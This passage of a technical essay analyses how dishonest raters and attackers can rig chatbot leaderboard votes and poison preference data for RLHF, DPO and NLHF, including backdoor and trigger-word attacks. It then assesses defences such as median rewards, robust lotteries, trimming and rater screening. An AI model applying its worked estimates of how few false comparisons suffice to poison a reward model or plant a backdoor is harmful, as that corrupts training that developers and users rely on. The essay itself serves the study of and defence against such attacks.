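A rater who knows only what the current chatbot answers can gain less by lying. When the only information Holliday and colleagues gave the networks was who would win if everyone voted honestly, lying gained them almost nothing or left them worse off under Minimax and Split Cycle. Under instant runoff, the networks still achieved 30–40% of the ideal liar's gain.

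The networks also learned to profit under Nanson's rule, although making a chosen candidate win under it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. This supports the earlier doubt that hardness results for Borda protect developers in practice, since a liar can gain on average without solving every case.

With more candidates, an ideal liar gained more, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain. It isn't clear whether this pattern would hold with the hundreds of possible responses to a prompt. The method chose among all possible rankings, 720 for six candidates, and Holliday and colleagues say it isn't feasible with more than six. They also didn't test coalitions, which are probably a bigger threat to a large training dataset than a lone voter.

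### Rigging leaderboard votes

Public chatbot leaderboards offer evidence from much larger datasets. Earlier examples showed how few votes it can take to change the Chatbot Arena ranking. Other researchers have studied how someone could use false votes to promote a particular model there.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) presents attacks that use every vote to raise a chosen model's rank, including votes between two other models. Those votes can affect its rank because the fitted scores all depend on one another. An attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared would waste almost all of their votes, because the leaderboard had more than 190 models and, if it chose them uniformly, any given model would appear in only about 1% of comparisons. One version of the attack is designed for someone who sees only the published scores and not the past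 votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) traces the weakness to the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model's dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Its experiments, which use over 100,000 real preferences from LMArena, compare a computationally intensive strategy that recalculates all the scores after every vote with a simple rule of thumb that needs no recalculation. An attacker therefore doesn't need much computing power, but must work out which two models wrote the answers on the screen.

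Replacing the scores with a maximal lottery would only partly solve this problem. If one model beats all the others, votes between two other models can't affect its win. But if the models form a cycle, such votes can change each model's probability of being chosen. In the example with 600 raters, liars raised c's probability from zero to 94% by misreporting only their preference between a and b.

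Cheats can also benefit from more kinds of manipulation on a leaderboard than in a trained policy. Moving a model from 40th place to 30th may be worth money to its developer. Moving a response similarly in a reward model's ranking usually has little effect on the policy, because training favours the responses at the top. The von Neumann winner gives most weak responses no probability, so lying to promote one may change nothing until it becomes competitive. Attacks that move models around the middle of a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about either training method.

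### Poisoning the training data

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters training data to change a model's behaviour. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) lists several such experiments on preference data. Wang and others changed preference labels without altering the responses, as a dishonest rater could. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and others, 2024) added new preference pairs. Shi and others put trigger words into training prompts to influence how a model judged sentiment. Rando and Tramèr created a universal backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can switch on.

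These experiments show that poisoned preferences can change a language model, but they don't show how many false comparisons an attacker needs in general. Nika and colleagues studied that question mathematically for RLHF and DPO. In their analysis, the attacker tries to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target by adding as few comparisons as possible. They assume the attacker knows the training method, the honest data and the reference policy, and can find a pair of responses with any desired difference in their features, a combination of advantages that few real attackers have.

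Their bounds for RLHF without a penalty depend on the number of prompts and responses, how closely the attacker wants to match the target, and the amount and structure of the honest data. With a penalty, the number of prompts and responses no longer matters, and the bounds depend instead on the penalty's strength and the gap between the target and the reference policy.

A simple lower limit follows from the training objective they use. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with a list of weights w. For each comparison, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, so that x = w · z is the winner's lead in reward. Training minimises the usual loss plus (λ/2)|w|², a term that discourages large weights. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so

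sum of z / (1 + eˣ) = λw.

Multiplying both sides by w gives

sum of x / (1 + eˣ) = λ|w|².

The expression x/(1 + eˣ) never exceeds about 0.278, because a comparison has little effect on the weights once the model predicts it confidently. So if there is no honest data, the attacker needs at least λ|w|²/0.278 false comparisons, which is only nine when λ = 0.1 and the weight vector has norm 5.

Honest data raises the limit if it contradicts the attacker. Suppose an honest comparison favours a response that the attacker's reward scores 1 point below the alternative. It adds 0.73 to what the false comparisons must supply, so overcoming it takes at least 2.6 of them, and overcoming a thousand like it would take about 2,600. Attacks therefore need the fewest false comparisons where raters have left gaps in the data, as in the earlier example with links to a website.

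Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF when attacked, and that this tendency grows as the target moves further away. The same calculation suggests why. Let d be the distance between the target's weights and the reference policy's weights, and assume that the reward and the policy use the same features. Under RLHF with penalty strength b, the attacker has to teach reward weights of length b · d, because the policy divides the rewards by b. Under DPO, the term with λ applies to the policy's weights directly, so the relevant length is d. The lower limits are then

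λb²d²/0.278 for RLHF, and λd²/0.278 for DPO.

If b is 0.1, the limit is a hundred times higher for DPO. But this comparison assumes that the developer uses the same λ for both methods, and there is no particular reason to do so. A developer who trained DPO with a much smaller λ could lose the advantage. The result doesn't contradict the warning by Azar and others that DPO can drift all the way to a single response, because the analysis by Nika and colleagues includes an extra term with λ that limits how far the policy moves even when the comparisons are unanimous.

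Part of this reasoning could apply to NLHF. Developers can train a preference model with the same kind of loss, so each false comparison would again have a limited effect on the weights. But the attacker would also need to choose which win rates to falsify, and the equilibrium may be very sensitive to some of them and not at all to others. Nika and colleagues don't analyse that choice.

Kim and colleagues trained language models but left out NLHF because its algorithm doesn't support learning from a fixed dataset. They measured how often people would prefer each model's answers and how well each model represented different groups, but didn't test false labels. The attack evidence therefore covers only Borda-like methods. The smaller gain for NLHF in the film experiment doesn't establish that an NLHF-trained chatbot would resist poisoning. A fair test would use both methods to train models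 on the same poisoned comparisons, with penalties matched for close contests, and count how often each model gives the response the attacker wanted.

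## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A lone rater can exaggerate, a group can bury a rival, and an attacker can add false marks on one close pair. These attacks exploit different weaknesses, so stopping one often does nothing about the others. Developers can change the voting rule, train for the worst plausible data, discard suspicious comparisons, or change who rates and what they are paid.

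### Taking medians across raters

Methods that add up raters' rewards encourage exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two features, here called detail and friendliness. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. Answer a has 0.5 of each, and answer b has 0.75 of detail and no friendliness. The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If the first rater pretends to hate friendliness as much as they like detail, the total for a falls to 0.5 and b wins, which gives that rater 0.75 instead of 0.5.

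Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses medians instead of totals. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward for each labeler, as a weighted sum of known features.
2. Work out which weights are statistically compatible with each labeler's marks.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and repeat this for every compatible combination of weights.
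4. Give each policy the lowest reward that any of these medians assigns it, and choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

The method assumes that policies can adjust every feature independently, so that their average features fill a box (a hyperrectangle). If the weights are known exactly, the best policy then turns each feature fully up when its median weight is positive and fully down when it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a weight has no effect, because only its sign matters. Reporting the wrong sign can only move that feature against the labeler's own preference.

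Without the box, the median is open to manipulation. Suppose a policy can only give answer a or answer b, and there are three labelers:

| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | b |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | a |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | a |

The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so a scores 0.8 and b scores 0.75. If labeler 1 claims a weight of 1.5 on detail, the median for detail rises to 1.5, and b wins 1.125 to 1.05. Real answers often involve such trade-offs because a short answer can't also be exhaustive.

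Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can shift a median. The most a labeler can gain is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some features. κ must account for every policy that a lie could bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees only need data about the best policy. Labelers can't influence κ if the developer chooses the pairs they compare.

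The method needs a lot of data from each labeler. With 100 features, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only when each labeler has marked 10,000 comparisons. The bound on lost welfare includes this term multiplied by the number of labelers, so with 100 labelers, getting that part down to 0.1 would take 100 million comparisons each, ignoring constants. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may need far less data in practice, but it doesn't suit chatbot users who vote once or twice.

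The welfare guarantee also relies on the median being close to the mean. This is reasonable if labelers' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 60% of pupils give a weight of −0.1 to information about Pell Grants and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, so the method suppresses the information however many pupils take part. The method can achieve good welfare despite the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods only because the box and the symmetric weights exclude the hard cases.

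The method resists attackers with many accounts about as well as a majority vote does. If 60% of honest labelers favour a feature and 40% oppose it, false labelers must make up more than a sixth of the combined pool to reverse its sign.

### Averaging what raters want

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a single-model version of random dictatorship for raters who care only about a policy's expected impacts, meaning its average effect on a fixed list of features. Each rater names their favourite achievable impact, and the developer deploys a model whose impact is the average of those favourites.

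Each of n raters controls 1/n of the average, and each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the impacts. A rater who names anything other than their true favourite therefore lowers their own term and leaves the others unchanged. If one impact is the share of answers that repeat a political claim, attackers with 1% of the accounts can raise that share by at most one percentage point.

In exchange, the developer can no longer exclude anything. If 1% of raters honestly want the claim in every answer and everyone else wants it in none, 1% of answers will contain it. Averages can also hide bad outcomes. A model that writes one line half the time and 600 words the other half has about the same average length as one that always writes 300 words, but users may hate the first and like the second. The method is also unproven for free text, since the results cover only choices between two options.

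### Giving each response its worst result

Kim and colleagues designed a rule that comes close to random dictatorship but needs only the preference matrix. For each response, the rule finds u, the response's lowest win rate against any rival. The share of raters who rank a response first can't exceed its u. The rule then makes each response's probability proportional to its u.

In the colour example, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. These add up to 1, so the policy answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%, as random dictatorship would.

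The rule limits how far a group can promote its favourite by lying. Suppose a share s of the raters rank x first. They already support x in every contest, so no lie can raise u(x). Every other response keeps at least the share of honest raters who rank it first, so the other responses' values still add up to at least 1 − s. The probability of x is therefore at most

u(x) / (u(x) + 1 − s).

Since u(x) can't exceed 1, this is at most 1/(2 − s), which is below the simpler limit of (1 + s)/2 that Kim and colleagues state. A group with a third of the raters can get at most 60% by the first formula and 67% by the second.

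With the limit, the lie in the example with 600 raters raises c's probability only from 33% to 37%, whereas under the von Neumann winner it gave c 94%. In the near-tie example, an attacker who reverses two of the 100 marks between w and x lowers w's probability only from 48% to 47% under the new rule, compared with a fall from 100% to 11% under the von Neumann winner.

The drawback is that w, the Condorcet winner, had only 48% to begin with. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share. Their compromise multiplies each u by e^(βu) before calculating the probabilities. When β is zero, this is the original rule. As β grows, the policy approaches the Minimax rule and so elects Condorcet winners.

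In the film experiment, the original rule's choices beat a random film about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. With β = 1, lying raised a group's favourite by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for RLHF and 1.2 for NLHF. The rule's choices probably still beat a random film only slightly more than 60% of the time at this setting, because it changes the relative weights by less than a factor of three.

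The loss was much smaller on more realistic text. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. When simulated raters differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the original rule's answers beat the untrained model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for DPO. When they differed over style, the win rates were 84.0% and 84.8%.

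Adding copies of an answer increases its total probability under this rule, a weakness that these experiments don't cover. Suppose raters split evenly between w and x. If someone adds eight rewordings of w, and raters order the nine versions at random, x and all nine versions each have a u of 0.5. The nine versions together then get 90% of the probability, and x gets 10%. The limit on manipulation covers false rankings but not extra responses, so a developer who uses this rule should control which responses enter the pool.

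No method based on the matrix could avoid this problem entirely. Kim and colleagues prove that with m responses, no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/m of its share. In the example with copies, half the raters want x, but it gets 10%. That is one fifth of their share, exactly the limit for ten responses.

### Preparing for a different mix of raters

Recruiting honest users from one group can change the von Neumann winner without a single false mark. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes robust lotteries as an answer to such shifts. The developer divides raters into groups, computes a margin matrix for each, and decides how much of the population could plausibly move from some groups to others. This share is called the radius, ρ. The robust lottery is the distribution p that maximises

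the minimum, over all allowed mixes and all opponents, of p's expected margin.

This is the ordinary von Neumann winner when ρ = 0, and it guards against every possible mix when ρ = 1. A linear program can find it, and the program's size is proportional to the number of responses times the number of groups.

The earlier example with English and Spanish users shows what the radius does. The table gives the probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3.

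| English share of raters | Ordinary lottery | Robust, ρ = 0.1 | Robust, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 92%, 8%, 0% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 48% | 49%, 2%, 49% | 45%, 1%, 54% | 67%, 33%, 0% |

With ρ = 1, recruiting more Spanish users has no effect, because the lottery ignores the groups' sizes. The lottery also wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any model, whereas always using model 1 wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish users. But with ρ = 0.1, the lottery still changes abruptly as the mix of users shifts. A small shift changes the best achievable guarantee only slightly, but achieving it may require a very different lottery. A modest radius therefore limits the damage from a shift but doesn't keep the policy stable.

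A large radius ρ can let a few false raters change the result of a robust lottery. Suppose honest users prefer model 1 to each rival by 80% to 20%, and attackers who make up 1% of the raters register as a separate language group and always prefer model 3. With ρ = 1, the attackers' group counts as much as all the honest users combined, and model 3 gets 62.5% of the probability. If ρ is below about 0.36, model 1 wins under every allowed mix of groups and the attack fails. Developers who use robust lotteries should define groups that attackers can't easily join or invent.

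The same paper gives a formula for choosing the radius ρ from the number of groups and votes. For four groups and the 37,109 LMArena votes, ρ is about 0.024 at 95% confidence. This radius covers random error in the groups' shares, but deliberate recruitment could change those shares by far more. The developer would have to judge how much to allow for it.

On LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with ρ = 1 spread the probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The robust lottery's win rate was about two percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery. For the ordinary lottery, the drop was about six points. The robust lottery did better than the ordinary one in the worst-served language group and slightly worse in the best-served ones. The tests varied the weights of groups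 but assumed that the votes were honest.

### Preparing for errors in the preference matrix

Ahmed and colleagues propose Robust Nash Alignment to guard NLHF against errors in the win rates. It trains a policy to do well against the worst-case opponent and the worst-case preference matrix within a set distance of the estimated one. The distance is the KL divergence between the two matrices' win rates, summed over all pairs.

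A simplified version of the near-tie example shows how this helps. Suppose the developer has no penalty for drift, trusts the other two margins, and allows an error of up to 0.04 in the margin between w and x. With honest marks, the robust policy gives w 75% of the answers and x 25%. After an attacker reverses 2% of the marks, it gives w 25% and x 75%. The swing is still large, but smaller than under the ordinary von Neumann winner. The drawback is that x gets a quarter of the answers even when nobody cheats.

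The allowed distance is hard to choose because it is a total over all pairs. Changing a win rate from 51% to 49% adds only 0.0008 to the total, so a tiny allowance covers many near-ties. Changing it from 75% to 70% adds 0.0064. To allow for that much error on every pair among a hundred responses, a developer needs a total of about 32, which an imagined opponent could use to completely reverse more than fifty 75% majorities. The policy would then have to guard against attacks much worse than the one the developer had in mind.

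The full problem is hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier substitute with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference matrix and a variable that enforces the distance limit. They prove a bound on how far the substitute's value can be from the original's, but this bound is at least ρ/(4t), where ρ is now the permitted distance and t is the strength of the KL penalty. With ρ = 0.2 and t = 0.05, as in one of their experiments, ρ/(4t) is 1. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative unless a further technical condition holds.

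The experiments are more encouraging, although Ahmed and colleagues say these don't verify the guarantees. They compared the robust policy with an ordinary NLHF policy in 60 artificial three-response cycles, each with one narrow majority. When the errors were as large as the developer had assumed, the robust policy had a better worst-case result in all 60 and closed at least 91% of the gap to the best possible result. It could do worse than ordinary NLHF when the errors were much smaller than assumed, and a policy trained for a distance of 0.4 did worse in every cycle when the true distance was 0.05.

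They also trained a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, to summarise text, and had three other language models judge the summaries. The robust version beat one trained with Nash-MD in five of six comparisons, with win rates between 58% and 73%, and tied in the sixth. This is a reasonable test of honest disagreement, because the judges' preferences differed from those used in training. An attacker would probably be a harder test, because they would choose errors that help a particular response.

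### Avoiding bad losses

NLHF scores a response by its average win rate against the opponent's answers, so a response that does fairly well everywhere can get the same score as one that wins easily in most contests and loses badly in the rest. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a convex risk measure, a formula from finance that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases, such as the worst tenth.

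In Horwitz and colleagues' risk-sensitive preference games, the equilibrium has the same form as in NLHF, but R(y) is the risk-adjusted win rate. Developers can apply the same idea to groups of raters or to prompts. Training still needs only one policy that plays against itself. To prove that training converges quickly to a unique equilibrium, they assume that the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh the distortion that the risk measure introduces.

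They report that the risk-adjusted policies won about as many comparisons as ordinary ones and did better on safety, including on kinds of harm held out of training. Risk adjustment may help users whom an average neglects, but it doesn't defend against dishonest raters and could make some attacks easier. Suppose w beats each of ten equally common opponents 80% of the time, and false ratings reduce its win rate against one of them to 20%. Its overall average falls only to 74%, but its average against the worst tenth of opponents falls from 80% to 20%. An attacker could therefore damage w by corrupting its comparisons with just one opponent.

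### Removing suspicious comparisons

Trimmed estimation tries to remove false comparisons from the data. The developer assumes that a share ε of the comparisons is corrupt, fits a reward model, drops the share ε that fits worst, and refits. This easily catches false comparisons that contradict a strong consensus. For example, suppose a good response beats a weak one in 990 of 1,000 honest comparisons, and an attacker adds ten false losses. Dropping the ten worst-fitting comparisons restores the original 99% win rate.

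This makes trimming a natural defence for Borda-like methods, since burying means marking a strong response below weak ones. Trimming helps little with near-ties, which can decide the von Neumann winner. If w leads x by 51 to 49, a mark for x is hardly more surprising than a mark for w, so we can't tell from the fit which marks are false.

Trimming can even help the attacker. In the earlier example with links to a website, honest raters were split ten to ten, and the attacker added 20 marks in favour of the link. The fitted reward then favours the link, so the ten honest comparisons against it fit worst. Trimming them would leave only comparisons in favour of the link.

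Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for a pipeline that starts with trimming. They assume that an attacker can inspect the data and change any share ε of it, up to half, and that the developer knows ε. Their strongest result requires the honest data to cover every direction in which features can vary, with a coverage measure of at least 5ε. In the website example, the attacker supplied 0.02% of 100,000 comparisons, and honest comparisons about the link made up another 0.02%. The required coverage would be at least 0.1%, five times the honest share, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

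When it does apply, the error grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under a weaker assumption, that the data cover an equilibrium and every way one agent could deviate from it, the error grows with √ε. For 1% corruption, that means 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The procedures behind both results would take too long to run on large problems, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster one that finds a looser kind of equilibrium.

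"Equilibrium" has a different meaning in this work than in NLHF. Nika and colleagues study several agents, such as self-driving cars, that each have their own reward and act in a shared environment. The attacker corrupts the comparisons used to learn those rewards. NLHF's equilibrium is between versions of one language model and doesn't require rewards. A developer could trim the data for an NLHF preference model, but these theorems don't establish how close the resulting policy would be to the von Neumann winner.

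Assuming the wrong ε also does harm. If 10% of raters honestly disagree with the majority about a pair and the developer trims 10% of the marks on it, the minority disappears from the data.

### Paying raters or adjusting their weight

Several researchers have proposed payments that make it worthwhile for raters to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that many of these extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Under VCG, raters report how much money each outcome is worth to them, the developer picks the outcome with the highest total, and each rater pays for the loss their participation causes the others.

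For example, suppose two raters each value response w at $3 more than x, and a third values x at $4 more than w. Response w wins by $6 to $4. The third rater could make x win by claiming to value it at $10 more, but would then have to pay $6 for something worth $4 to them, a loss of $2.

If x really is worth $10 more to the third rater, x wins when they report honestly, and they are willing to pay the $6. VCG removes the reason to lie about one's valuation, but a rater with a large enough stake can still buy the outcome. It is also weak against multiple accounts. If the third rater opens a second account and both claim $10, x would still win if either account were removed, so neither pays anything.

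Developers normally pay raters rather than charge them. A simpler scheme would give contractors a bonus for each check question they answer correctly. This encourages careful work, but a contractor who could earn at most $50 in bonuses has little reason to refuse $500 from a company that wants its product recommended. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that financial incentives are often impractical, and their method avoids them.

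A scheme by Hao and Duan adjusts raters' influence over time. Raters give feedback one after another, and the developer combines it as a weighted average, increasing the weight of raters who prove more accurate. Lying reduces a rater's later influence, which discourages it as long as the rater wants to keep that influence.

Such weighting works best when answers are right or wrong. On questions of taste or politics, "accurate" may mean only "close to the majority". A patient attacker could also gain a high weight and then misuse it. Suppose honest raters err on 20% of questions, while an attacker errs on 10% of ordinary questions and lies on the 2% that concern their target. The attacker's overall error rate is about 12%, so the system would give them more weight than the honest raters. Hao and Duan also assume that raters want to influence the estimated reward, but many care only about the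 final policy.

### Screening unvetted users

Developers can also screen raters before using their marks. Suppose 10% of accounts are false, and a screening test removes 90% of them but also rejects 5% of honest users. False accounts then make up about 1.2% of the remaining pool. That is below both the 10% needed to bury a leading response among ten and the nearly 2% of new marks needed to reverse a 51% majority.

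Identity checks also make attacks more expensive. If each verified account costs $5, the 112 accounts needed to bury a rival in the earlier Borda example cost $560, and the 1,001 accounts needed to change the von Neumann winner cost about $5,000.

Screening does nothing about vetted raters with strong opinions, and it can itself change the result if it rejects one group more often than another. Suppose 52% of applicants are English-speaking and 48% Spanish-speaking, and a test wrongly rejects 10% of the first group but only 2% of the second. Spanish-speaking raters become a narrow majority of those who pass, which is enough to change the von Neumann winner in the example with three models. Tests that measure agreement with other raters are especially risky because they tend to reject honest raters who hold minority views.

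Combining defences makes sense because they have different weaknesses. For instance, screening and trimming reduce the number of false marks, and Robust Nash Alignment can then use a smaller allowance for error to guard against those that remain. The table lists the attacker that each defence works best against.

| Defence | Best suited to | Main cost or gap | Tested with NLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
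| Median of separate rewards | Lone raters who exaggerate | Needs many marks per rater and independent features | No; it fits rewards |
| Averaging favourite impacts | Lone raters, and small groups of false accounts | Can't exclude minority wishes; unproven for free text | No |
| Population-proportional rule | Groups that promote a shared favourite | Condorcet winner no longer certain; copies gain probability | Compared with it on film rankings |
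| Robust lotteries | Recruitment that changes the mix of raters | Needs trustworthy groups and a chosen radius | On lotteries over finished models, not in training |
| Robust Nash Alignment | Small errors or false marks in close contests | Gives probability to weaker responses; hard to set the distance | Yes, with changed preferences and judges |
| Risk-sensitive games | Uneven performance, not lying | May increase the effect of one corrupted contest | Yes, for performance across groups and harms |
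| Trimmed estimation | False marks that contradict a clear consensus | Removes honest minorities; weak in near-ties | No |
| VCG payments | Lone raters with modest stakes | Favours the wealthy; fails against multiple accounts | No |
| Accuracy weighting | Careless raters and persistent liars | Needs right answers; patient attackers gain weight | No |
| Screening | Attackers with many false accounts | Can skew the population; misses vetted liars | No |
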